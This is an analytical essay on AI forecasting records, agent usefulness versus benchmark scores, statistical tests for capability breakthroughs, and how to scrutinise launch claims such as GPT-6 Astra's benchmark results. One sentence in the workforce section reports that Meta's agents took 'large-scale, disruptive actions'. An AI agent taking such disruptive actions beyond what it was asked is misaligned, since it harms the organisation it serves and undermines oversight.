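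On 13 August Cotra scored these and eight other predictions with help from two AI models, Fable and Sol. Fable rated it likely that an agent had already organised such a party without anyone documenting it, while Sol rated this unlikely. Cotra leaned towards Sol's assessment and marked the party as unclear. To her, all the parts seemed to exist, but nobody appeared to be putting them together. She also thought agents might manage a party only with more setup and spending than a child's party is worth, which would mean they had the ability but weren't broadly usable.

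Cotra had no doubt that AI agents still could not plan a wedding, because someone could make money from one that did and she expected she would have heard about the first success. Across all ten predictions, AI was reaching her milestones roughly 30–50% faster than she had expected. Progress in mathematics was far ahead of her predictions, but progress on errands was only about on schedule.

In January, Cotra's median forecast for the longest software time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours. By March she thought this was much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours. METR's November estimate was up to 27 hours, so her January forecast has been closer so far. The comparison is only rough because METR has since switched to harder tasks.

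There is little sign that planning a wedding has become easier for agents since August. Konsel-Taylor (2026), in *AI can plan your dream event*, published on 3 December, accepts that agents can book a venue and move money in seconds, but tells couples to use AI for ideas and make the final decision themselves. She cites a September survey by the travel company Greetwell, which found that AI had sent one in six travellers who used its recommendations to a place or activity that didn't exist. Konsel-Taylor works in events, so she has a professional interest in whether couples rely on AI, and the survey is about bad recommendations, which an agent could in principle check before booking. But a couple can't easily redo a wedding, so they would reasonably want far more reliability than someone ordering lunch.

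### Agents and the workforce in 2025

The best-known prediction about agents came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote in January 2025 that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, said ChatGPT would start doing things in the real world, such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, predicted a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars.

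A year later the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport concluded that none of this had happened. He argues in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that the industry generalised too far from programming. Coding agents had become very good at problems with many steps, but that skill didn't carry over to other work as quickly as the industry had expected. In one of his examples, ChatGPT agent spent 14 minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website.

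Newport also quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus, who said the language models behind these agents could never do what the companies had promised. This is a much stronger claim than saying that agents weren't ready in 2025. It now looks wrong for short tasks, since agents built on large language models score above 90% on OSWorld.

Newport's verdict is fair for office work and errands, but Altman's prediction partly came true in programming. By September 2025, Claude Code was bringing in more than $500 million a year and its use had grown more than tenfold in three months, according to an announcement that Lifland and Kokotajlo quote. Newport treats coding agents as the exception, because companies didn't produce an equivalent for other jobs. Altman's prediction is also hard to grade, because he said only that agents "may" join the workforce and didn't say how large a change in output would be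 material.

In 2026 the gap between programming and other work remained. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote in April that coding agents had "exploded in usefulness and popularity", and that Claude Code's yearly revenue had passed $2.5 billion. Agents for other office work also improved greatly, and some companies now use them for narrow, repeated workflows. Replacing staff with agents has proved harder. In August, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) linked to an Ars Technica report on Meta's abandoned plan to reorganise around AI. The plan included cutting some teams by 60%, and Meta's agents had taken "large-scale, disruptive actions". This is only one company's experience, but it fits the view that agents were useful well before they could take over a team's work.

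Todd suggests a rough rule, based on the 18 months he reviewed, that what AI company leaders say will happen in six months usually takes six to 18 months. If the same ratio held for year-ahead forecasts, Altman's agents would have been due between the end of 2025 and the end of 2027. Newport would then be right about 2025, but it would be too early to judge the prediction in general.

### Were scores easier to forecast than usefulness?

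The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Epoch AI, said that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. The record on agents fits this quite well. OSWorld scores exceeded the survey's forecasts and rose at close to the pace AI 2027 predicted, while few people seemed to be using an agent to book trips or fill in forms.

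Revenue is a counterexample. In the AI Digest survey, forecasters predicted the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025, calculated from the latest monthly rate. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Forecasters were also too confident, since only 57.7% of their 80% ranges contained the result. Metaculus forecasters also underestimated revenue, expecting $16.3 billion.

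The survey caused some of this error by giving a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used an OpenAI number from August 2024. The true figure at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would give about $22 billion from the right starting figure, so the old number explains roughly 40% of the error. The rest arose because revenue grew faster than forecast, almost fivefold. Some respondents may also have thought the question meant total revenue for the year, but of the 33 who explained their answers, only two clearly did.

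Revenue forecasts for 2026 were also too low. Todd reports that superforecasters, people with excellent records at forecasting world events, expected the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. It passed $100 billion a year in July. AI 2027 predicted that the largest AI company would have revenue at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic's rate that month was around $65 billion.

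Customers therefore found AI worth paying for sooner than almost anyone expected. But these revenue totals include chatbots, coding agents and models sold to other companies, and they don't show how much came from agents that use ordinary software through the screen. Revenue could have grown fivefold even if nobody had used such agents. Some of the money also pays for experiments that customers will later abandon.

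People underestimated revenue but overestimated how soon agents would take on ordinary office work and how concerned the public would be about AI, so Patel's contrast is too simple. Usefulness does seem harder to forecast than benchmark scores. Epoch AI thinks this is partly because forecasters had less good data on real-world effects to extrapolate from. A benchmark also has a fixed set of tasks and a published history, whereas use depends on prices, trust and whether companies change how they work.

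Even the good record on scores comes mainly from the AI Digest respondents. In August 2025 Todd joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose forecasters were generally more cautious. He was more optimistic than most of them and predicted 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but the best score was already 40% by the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. Most of the panel also expected the time horizon at 80% reliability to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. The panel did better on employment and GDP. Most forecasters expected little change in either by now, and Todd agrees there hasn't been much.

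## How can a sudden breakthrough be told from steady progress?

A capability breakthrough is a jump in ability to a level well above what the earlier trend predicted for that date. To recognise one, an analyst needs a way to measure ability, a record of past scores and a rule for projecting future scores from that record. Small changes in any of these can make the same result look like a breakthrough or like a few months of ordinary progress.

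### Counting a jump in years

One way to measure a jump is by how many years early it came. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a historical survey from a group that researches the future of AI, gives the example of a technology that stood at 600 units five years ago and was gaining two units a year. If it now reaches 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five, so the jump came 95 years early. AI Impacts calls such a jump a discontinuity.

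AI Impacts examined 38 trends, from bridge spans to book production. Twenty had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate, and 15 had one equal to at least a century. Many of these jumps came from patchy historical data, so the researchers also judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point departed from it. Only ten events produced jumps of a century or more that met this standard, and they affected 12 of the 38 trends. Large, clear jumps are probably rarer in technology as a whole, because AI Impacts picked trends that seemed likely to contain them.

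Nuclear weapons are the most dramatic example. They were about 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend in energy released per kilogram of explosive. AI Impacts found no clear progress in energy per dollar, though the evidence on cost is weak. So a technology may be a breakthrough on one measure but not on another.

The survey found smaller jumps in AI. No chess program between 1984 and 2018 was ten years ahead of the trend. One in 2007 was a bit over five years ahead, according to AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. AlexNet, the neural network that won a famous image-recognition contest in 2012, also fell short of ten years, although the researchers had only two earlier years of results to compare it with. But ten years is a very high bar for computer-using agents. The best single model's score on OSWorld rose from 22% to 63% in one year, so it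 is better to measure how far a result is ahead of the trend in months.

### Choosing the earlier trend

The size of a jump depends heavily on the curve an analyst draws through the earlier data. Between 1637 and 1876, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest ships jumped at least ten years ahead of a linear or exponential trend eleven times. A hyperbolic curve, which steepens faster and faster, also fits the record, and the tonnage made no such jumps relative to that curve. The *Great Eastern*, a huge civilian ship, was about 400 years early on the exponential trend and 11 to 13 years early on the hyperbolic one.

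Measuring jumps in years also exaggerates those that follow a period of slow progress, because it divides by the earlier rate. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the next record holder, Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.5 almost a year later. Six weeks after that, GPT-4 Turbo scored 127.6. At the previous year's pace, that gain of 1.1 points would have taken more than three years. But the uncertainty range around each score was about six to nine points wide, so it would be unreasonable to call the gain a breakthrough.

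A change in the pace of progress can matter more than a jump, and measuring jumps in years of progress may miss it. Around the time of the first jet-propelled car, the land speed record went from rising by 1.8 mph a year to rising by 164 mph a year. AI Impacts found no jump equal to ten years of progress when it compared the records with a single straight line, but it found four when it split the same records into several lines.

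### Testing for a break

Statistical tests can measure a jump and a change of pace separately. The analyst first fits a straight line, a + bt, to all the scores, where t is time in years. A second model adds c + d(t − T) for scores after a suspected break at date T, where c is the immediate jump and d is the change in yearly progress.

The line with a break always fits at least as well as the straight line, because setting c and d to zero gives the straight line. The comparison therefore has to penalise the extra parameters. A common rule is the Bayesian information criterion, n ln(RSS/n) + k ln(n), where n is the number of scores, RSS is the sum of the squared errors and k is the number of values fitted. The model with the lower total is preferred. With 13 scores, c and d add 5.1 to the penalty, so the break has to reduce RSS by a third. If the analyst also chose T by looking at the data,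 the reduction has to be about 45%. With 100 scores and T fixed in advance, 9% would be enough.

Another approach is to hide the later scores, fit each model to the earlier ones and see which model better predicts those that were hidden. This is closer to what a forecaster has to do, and it counts against a curve that follows every bump in the earlier scores. But it requires scores from both before and after the break.

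New benchmarks and new models rarely provide enough data for either method. A single score after the break can fit an immediate jump and a faster pace equally well. A line drawn through two scores fits them exactly, so any luck in those scores affects the estimated pace. Suppose an index rises 14 points a year and scores scatter around the trend by about two points. Five new records spread evenly over six months would measure the new pace to within about 10 points a year, which is enough to detect a doubling but not a 40% speed-up. Detecting the smaller change would take about ten records over a full year.

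Uneven release dates can make steady progress look like a sudden breakthrough. In Anthropic's figures for OSWorld 2.0, listed by Steel.dev, Claude Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 55.7%, and Claude Fable 5, released twelve days later, had 66.1%. The gain is 0.44 in log-odds, or about two and a half months of progress at the pace of the original OSWorld. The next gain, to 70.6% for Claude Opus 5, took more than six weeks and was half as large. On a chart, these releases look like a leap followed by a slowdown, but Anthropic may simply have finished two models at about the same time.

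Someone who checks every release will also get false alarms. If each new record has a 5% chance of landing above the expected range by luck, there is about an even chance that at least one of the next 13 will do so.

### Has AI progress sped up?

In April 2026, Epoch AI applied tests like these to its capabilities index, METR's time horizons, a mathematics index and WeirdML V2, which tests models on machine-learning code. It fitted eight curves to each set of scores, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date, and compared how well each curve predicted scores up to six months ahead. It also repeated the analysis with daily values interpolated between releases, so that clusters of releases would not count too heavily.

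On the first three measures, two separate lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024. They started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. That test allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. It also had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so a real break could have gone unnoticed.

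The evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence that it did so abruptly. Several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well on individual measures. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated a 90% acceleration of the index to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out, and a 40% acceleration of METR's time horizons to October. Epoch AI acknowledges that its work on detecting accelerations assumed a single breakpoint, and that real accelerations might be more gradual.

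In September Epoch AI updated the index's trends to 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. When the first reasoning models appeared, their trend line was about 4.7 points above the other models' line, equal to about nine months of progress at the older pace. So the best-documented break in recent AI progress would be less than a tenth of the size AI Impacts counts as even a moderate discontinuity. The faster pace mattered more, adding about 16 points to the gap over two years, more than three times the initial jump.

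A recent comment by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), disputes this account of an industry-wide break by looking at each company separately. Progress in OpenAI's models sped up in 2024, and the industry's trend followed because those models held most of the records. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up only in late 2025, also by a factor of about two. On this reading, each company sped up once, when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. That would weaken the popular explanation that Anthropic sped up because AI was helping to build AI. The argument is plausible, but the data for individual companies are sparse, and two speed-ups of similar size could still have different causes.

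A deeper objection is that an acceleration on the index may not mean an equal acceleration in ability, because the scale depends on assumptions in the statistical model. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 isn't necessarily the same increase in intelligence as a rise from 115 to 130. The essay also suggests that the index and METR's time horizons may share a measurement fault, in which case their agreement about 2024 would be weaker evidence. Predictions of the index's future scores can still be tested, whatever the units mean.

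### Did the 2026 models beat the trend?

The table compares three 2026 record holders with the trend for reasoning models that Epoch AI calculated from data available on 1 September. Epoch AI included Fable 5 when fitting the trend, so only the other two models can be used to test it.

| Model | Date | Index score | Trend | 90% range for the next record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 | 162.0 | 158.9–166.9 |
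| GPT-6 Astra | Early September | 166 | 165.3 | 162.0–170.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 174 | 167.9 | 164.4–173.9 |

Astra's score of 166 was on trend, less than three weeks ahead of the trend line (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics part of the index, but its score of 164 on software engineering was below Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

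Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 beat the trend for reasoning models. Its score was about six points above the trend line, or five months ahead, at the edge of the expected range. Against the old trend for models without reasoning, the same score would be more than four years ahead. The reasoning trend is the fairer comparison because every recent record holder is a reasoning model.

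Even five months may be an overestimate, because the scale seems to have shifted. Astra's listed score had risen from 166 to 169 by November. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new way of calculating the index, which may explain the rise. If the change raised all the leading scores by three points, Fable 5.2 would be less than three months ahead. The new index is also sensitive to how perfect scores are handled, according to *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026). A perfect score has infinite log-odds, so the analyst has to replace it with a slightly lower score, and the results depend on which one the analyst chooses. This matters more as leading models get perfect scores on more tests.

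Fable 5.2 is therefore this year's best candidate for a jump in general ability, though the jump would be small. Distinguishing a faster pace of progress from one unusually good model would take several more records above the old trend line.

### Do abilities appear suddenly as models grow?

Researchers have had a similar argument about model size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not predict it. On three-digit addition, for example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across a wide range of sizes, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

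These jumps occur as scale increases, so they don't necessarily mean that progress over time is sudden. But if an ability appears only above a certain size, the first model released above that size will seem to have gained it suddenly.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring method often creates the jump. For example, a ten-digit answer might earn credit only if every digit is right. As the accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the share of fully correct answers rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. The score stays near zero and then rises sharply, even though the model improves steadily.

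A sudden jump in test results can come from the way the test is scored. "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested this by rescoring GPT-3 models' arithmetic according to how far each answer was from the correct one, and the improvement became smooth. The paper also looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests on which others had reported emergent abilities, meaning abilities that appear suddenly as models get larger. More than 92% of these reported abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and a form of multiple-choice grading, neither of which gives credit for a near miss.

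Wei and colleagues had raised this possibility in 2022 but thought it an incomplete explanation, because some classification tasks also showed jumps. Wei later added that all-or-nothing scoring often measures what users care about. Someone who asks for a sum, for example, has no use for an answer with only most of the digits correct. That is a good reason to use this scoring, but it doesn't show that anything abrupt happened inside the model.

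Later experiments suggest that scoring doesn't explain every sudden jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by their size. On some tests, models performed no better than chance until their prediction error fell below a certain level. The pattern remained when the researchers used scores that change gradually. The threshold was therefore a level of general skill, which itself improved smoothly.

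A jump may also be predictable, even when small models' ordinary scores give no sign of it. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability to do it appear in smaller models than it otherwise would. In some cases they could then predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much computing power would have the ability without the extra training.

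### One comparison scored several ways

The same question arises for agents on OSWorld 2.0, because the benchmark has both an all-or-nothing score (binary completion) and a partial score. The table compares XLANG Lab's run of Claude Opus 4.8 with Snorkel AI's run of Claude Opus 5, using figures from Steel.dev.

| | Binary completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
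| Claude Opus 5 | 31.43% | 68.31% |
| Gain in percentage points | 10.8 | 13.5 |
| Relative gain | 53% | 25% |
| Fall in failures | 14% | 30% |
| Rise in log-odds | 0.569 | 0.575 |

A company could accurately announce that its agent finishes 50% more tasks, and a sceptic could accurately reply that the share of unfinished tasks fell by only a seventh. The partial score grew less in proportion than the share of finished tasks, but more in percentage points, because it started higher. The two gains are almost identical in log-odds, so these results give no sign that all-or-nothing scoring has made steady progress look like a leap.

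The near-perfect match is partly luck. When XLANG Lab let Claude Opus 4.7 send several actions at once, its binary completion rose from 13.9% to 18.2% while its partial score fell from 49.1% to 48.9%. An agent can finish more of the tasks it was close to finishing without passing more checks overall.

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled either. The settings were similar, but different organisations ran the tests, and Steel.dev doesn't say whether Snorkel AI used the June release or the revised August one. Anthropic's own partial scores for the two models, 55.7% and 70.6%, give a rise of 0.65, which is reassuringly close.

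Snorkel AI's leaderboard has another row for Opus 5, though, with 44.3% binary completion and a partial score of 77.7%. Using that row roughly doubles both gains, to 1.12 and 1.06 in log-odds. Anthropic released the two models eight weeks apart, and at the original OSWorld's pace, log-odds would rise by about 0.33 in that time. On binary completion, Opus 5 was about six weeks or four and a half months ahead of that pace, depending on the row. The choice of row matters far more than the choice between binary and partial scores.

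### Three events that look alike

People often describe three different events as sudden breakthroughs. In the first, the models' ability jumps. In the second, their ability improves steadily but passes the point where it becomes useful. In the third, a company releases a product that reveals an ability its models already had.

A jump in underlying ability should stand out from a well-established trend and appear on several tests, including some that the developer didn't choose. It should also remain when the scoring rule changes. If the gain disappears when the older model runs in the same harness (the software around the model) with the same number of steps, the harness probably caused it. Users benefit either way, but a gain from a better harness may be a one-off and so be weak evidence of how the next model will perform.

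An agent can become worth using without a sudden jump in reliability. Suppose a 96-minute task takes 30 minutes to delegate and check. If the agent succeeds 20.6% of the time, delegating loses the user about ten minutes on average. At 31.4% the user breaks even, and at 42% they save about ten minutes. The agent's reliability has risen steadily over a few months, but the user has gone from having no reason to delegate the task to having reason to delegate it every time.

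Such a switch looks sudden across the economy only if many users have similar thresholds. If their thresholds vary widely, steady improvement leads to steady adoption. A person who can check the result in ten minutes would have switched earlier, while one who needs an hour to check it should still wait.

A product launch can be sudden even if the technology has not changed. Claude Cowork gained control of the mouse and keyboard in March 2026, but developers had been able to buy that ability from Anthropic since October 2024. Someone who first saw it in Cowork saw 17 months of progress at once. Most people judge an ability by the first version they try, so a launch can change public opinion more than the improvements that preceded it.

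A jump in general ability may not take a model past the threshold that matters to an employer. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top Epoch AI's index, and Fable 5.2 was ahead of the earlier trend. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested them and four other models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

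### What happened in September 2026?

For computer use, GPT-6 Astra's release in September looks like steady progress that crossed several thresholds. The table compares Astra with OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and with the best competing model listed in OpenAI's launch announcement. All scores come from that announcement.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best rival | GPT-6 Astra | Log-odds gain over Sol | Log-odds gain over best rival |
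|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 17.8% | 30.2% | 99.9% | 8.44 | 7.74 |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 76.9% | 87.3% | 92.7% | 1.34 | 0.61 |
| AutomationBench | 18.1% | 31.4% | 41.4% | 1.16 | 0.43 |
| OSWorld 2.0, offline tasks, partial score | 65.7% | 70.2% | 72.6% | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 53.6% | 55.5% | 59.3% | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 72.7% | 73.8% | 74.1% | 0.07 | 0.02 |

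Astra came out about two months after Sol. At the pace of progress on the original OSWorld, a rise of roughly 0.3 would be expected in that time, and OpenAI measured a rise of that size on OSWorld 2.0. The gain over Claude Opus 5, released in late July, was even smaller. The big gain on ScreenSpot-Pro, which measures how well agents find controls on the screen, apparently helped little with long tasks, where agents mostly fail for other reasons.

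ARC-AGI-3 is the one result in the table that looks like a real jump. It tests whether a model can work out how to act in unfamiliar environments, and Astra used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, the organisation behind the test, called this a "meaningful step change" in a statement that OpenAI published. OpenAI ran Astra in its own harness, with two settings changed. Log-odds exaggerate gains when scores are close to 100%, but even a score of 99% would have been a log-odds gain of 5.4 over the best rival, far too large for scoring alone to explain.

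An agent that learns unfamiliar environments quickly should cope better with unfamiliar office software. The ordinary gain on OSWorld 2.0 suggests that the new skill didn't carry over very far, though that benchmark contains little company-specific software. It is also risky to judge progress by the most impressive result in a long launch announcement. The same announcement lists scores of 61.2 for Astra, 60.9 for Sol and 65.7 for Claude Fable 5.1 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests.

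Artificial Analysis (2026), the benchmarking firm behind that index, also found uneven progress. On its knowledge test, Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, compared with 92% for Sol. On multi-week office projects, Astra scored about 90 Elo points higher than Sol, which on the usual Elo scale means evaluators would prefer its work about 63% of the time. Sol still did better on presentation.

Agents did cross some thresholds in September. Astra took about 90 seconds on short OSWorld tasks, compared with 112 for the median person. In OpenAI's simulation of longer tasks, Sol took about 1.9 times as long as Astra. If the same ratio held on short tasks, Sol would have needed about 170 seconds. One model generation would then have taken OpenAI's agents from clearly slower than the median person to slightly faster, and anyone who had rejected agents because they were slow would have noticed a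 sudden change.

Part of what people noticed was the launch itself. OpenAI updated the Codex harness when it released Astra, so the 1.9-fold speed-up it reported on web tasks doesn't show how much the model contributed. Astra's abilities also predate its release, since OpenAI says the model had already helped to solve long-standing mathematical problems.

Release dates can create a break in a trend even when research proceeds smoothly. If a company usually waits four months between finishing a model and selling it, then cuts the wait to two, its next model will appear two months ahead of the trend. On Epoch AI's index, that would put the model about 2.4 points above the trend, which is a substantial part of Fable 5.2's lead.

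## What should be checked when a striking demonstration appears?

A launch usually combines a few video clips with a table of scores, and the company selling the agent chooses both. The seven checks below help to show how much the clips and scores prove. The early checks need little more than the launch page and its footnotes, and the last needs access to the agent. Most of the examples come from OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026.

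### 1. Did the company select or edit the clips?

A viewer can easily mistake one good run for typical performance. OpenAI's launch page has clips of everyday tasks, with titles such as "Filling in a Form 1040" (an American tax return), "DMV appointment" and "Apartment hunting". OpenAI explains in a footnote that the clips are "edited excerpts" and that the times shown are the elapsed times of the actual runs. A viewer can therefore judge the agent's speed from the stated time but not from the pace of the clip, and a cut may hide a mistake that the agent later fixed.

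The number of runs behind each clip matters more, but the footnote doesn't give it. An agent that finishes a task only 30% of the time has an 83% chance of producing at least one successful recording in five attempts.

### 2. Did anyone change the tasks or the grading?

A change in the test can look like progress in the model. OpenAI's score of 72.6% for Astra on OSWorld 2.0 covers only the tasks that work without internet access. The company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 62.6% on the full set when it launched, but 65.7% on the August version of the offline tasks. Comparing Astra with Sol's older score would show a gain of ten points instead of seven.

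Changes to the test had a larger effect on Anthropic's figures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published two days before Astra's launch, gives the model a score of 77.9% on OSWorld 2.0, compared with the 70.6% Anthropic had earlier reported for Claude Opus 5. The new run used the benchmark's August tasks with later repairs, some of which Anthropic had proposed to XLANG Lab. When Anthropic reran Opus 5 under the same conditions, it scored 75.4%, so about two-thirds of the apparent gain came from changes to the test.

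OpenAI left Fable 5.1's score out of its table, noting that the Claude scores in the table used the official settings, not Anthropic's modified tasks and grading. This was reasonable because the results aren't comparable, but it left Astra with the highest score in the row. Opus 5 was tested on both versions, which allows a rough comparison. Astra scored 2.4 points higher than Opus 5 on the offline tasks, and Fable 5.1 scored 2.5 points higher than Opus 5 on Anthropic's version, so the two newer models were probably about level.

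Changes to grading can also make a score more accurate. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two AI models judged every run, and two groups of people reviewed all the disputed cases and a sample of the rest. The paper found that 15.3% of the failures were scored wrongly, either because the checker had rejected a valid answer or because the task was broken. The share was 17.5% on the original OSWorld, where one task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

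If 17.5% of an agent's recorded failures were actually successes, a score of 60% should have been 67%. But Dong and colleagues audited only failures, so they couldn't tell how many passes were undeserved, and undeserved passes happen too. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* gives the example of a request for the shortest walking route, where a checker that tested only the stops on the way would also accept a driving route.

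### 3. Who ran the test, and in which harness?

OpenAI ran Astra on OSWorld 2.0 itself but attributes Opus 5's score of 70.2% to a run by XLANG Lab. This is better than OpenAI testing Opus 5 itself, since it couldn't have given the rival model a poor setup, but Astra's own score is still not independent. The Opus 5 score may also have been hard to look up. OpenAI links to the official leaderboard, but Yutori noted on launch day that the board hadn't changed since 25 June, about a month before Opus 5 came out.

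The harness made a far bigger difference on ARC-AGI-3, the test of unfamiliar environments. ARC Prize, which owns the test, reports two results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which gives every model the same simple interface and lets it keep its own notes. It scored 99.9% in a second harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

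Many reports compared that 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. (When OpenAI's table is copied as plain text, Sol's score appears as 17.8% because a footnote number runs into it.) The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own launch coverage made this comparison, and says the fair one is 62.7% against 7.8%.

Measured in log-odds, Astra's lead over Opus 5 falls from 7.7 to about 1.4 when both use the standard harness, which weakens the case that its result was a leap in the model itself. That lead is still large. But Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 5, which normally scores about 30%, reached 99.95% in the company's own harness, so a near-perfect score was possible without Astra. The two near-perfect scores don't show that the models are equal, because Strands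 was promoting its product and its harness may give more help than OpenAI's.

OpenAI had published evidence of the same effect five weeks before the launch. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the two settings and includes a clip of Sol labelled as sped up.

It also helps to know who paid for a test and which version of the model was tested. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark on which its o3 model's score jumped, and that the funding became public only on the day OpenAI unveiled o3. In 2025, Meta denied reports that it had published scores from an internal version of Llama 4 instead of the public one, but its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later said the company had "fudged" the results.

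### 4. How many attempts did the agent get?

A success rate depends on how many attempts the agent is allowed. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, in one attempt and 99.2% within four. Both figures are accurate, but only the first measures how often a single request succeeds, which is what matters to someone who wants an expense claim filed correctly the first time.

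Companies can also repeat the whole test and report the best result. Steel.dev lists Google's score for Gemini 4 Argon as the best of three runs, whereas Anthropic averages five. If a model's runs typically vary by two points around their average, the best of three will be about 1.7 points too high. OpenAI reports the highest score at any effort level, which can also raise the result.

That choice probably explains a change that puzzled reporters. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that a draft sent to the press gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, while the live page gave 99.9% or more. ARC Prize's results include both numbers, 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% one or two settings lower, so OpenAI may have switched to the higher score.

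Forlini also compared archived copies of the launch page and found that five metrics had changed within hours. Astra's hallucination rate fell from 4.2% to 2%, then returned to 4.2%. Fable 5.1's score on the hardest FrontierMath problems fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. Some changes helped Anthropic, whose models' scores rose on a health benchmark.

Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that companies can quickly rerun tests under different conditions to get better numbers. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI wasn't surprised by late changes, because the model, settings and grading are often still changing just before a launch. The reversals fit Chen's explanation at least as well as they fit deliberate inflation, but they make first-day scores a poor basis for comparison. It helps to save the page on the first day and check it again a week later.

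### 5. Did the model train on the tasks?

A model can score highly without having the skill if its training data included the answers. OpenAI tested for this in cybersecurity because Astra's training data might have included older software flaws. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which covers known flaws, but 39.0% on a new set of 20 flaws from June to August 2026. The new flaws may be harder, and some may be impossible to exploit under the rules, so the drop doesn't prove memorisation. Still, 39.0% is the safer guide to how Astra would do on an unpublished flaw.

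The launch table has no such comparison for computer use. Dong and colleagues warn that public instructions and reference files can end up in training data. OpenAI's subset has the advantage of using only offline tasks, which keeps an agent from looking up answers while it works, but the model may still have learned them in training.

### 6. What does a run cost?

An agent may be able to do a task only at a price nobody would pay. Browser Use's *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 finished 80 of 100 web tasks for $580.87. That is $5.81 per attempt and $7.26 per finished task, not including the cost of checking the work. Browser Use makes the software that ran the test, but it had little reason to exaggerate the cost.

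A model's price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a finished task. Astra's price per token at launch was two and a half times Sol's, but its cost per task in Artificial Analysis's tests was only 75% higher, according to The Next Web. Running a model at higher effort can also reduce the total cost. In ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra cost $48,090 at medium effort and $26,098 at maximum effort, where it scored 24 points higher.

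OpenAI sells a fast mode for Astra that is up to twice as fast for twice the price, so a buyer should ask which mode produced an advertised time.

### 7. Can outsiders repeat it on tasks they choose?

The most important check is whether the system succeeds at tasks the company doesn't know about, because the company can't have selected them. This was hard to check on Astra's first day, because OpenAI was limiting the release to certain business customers at first, with ordinary subscribers to follow within days (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*).

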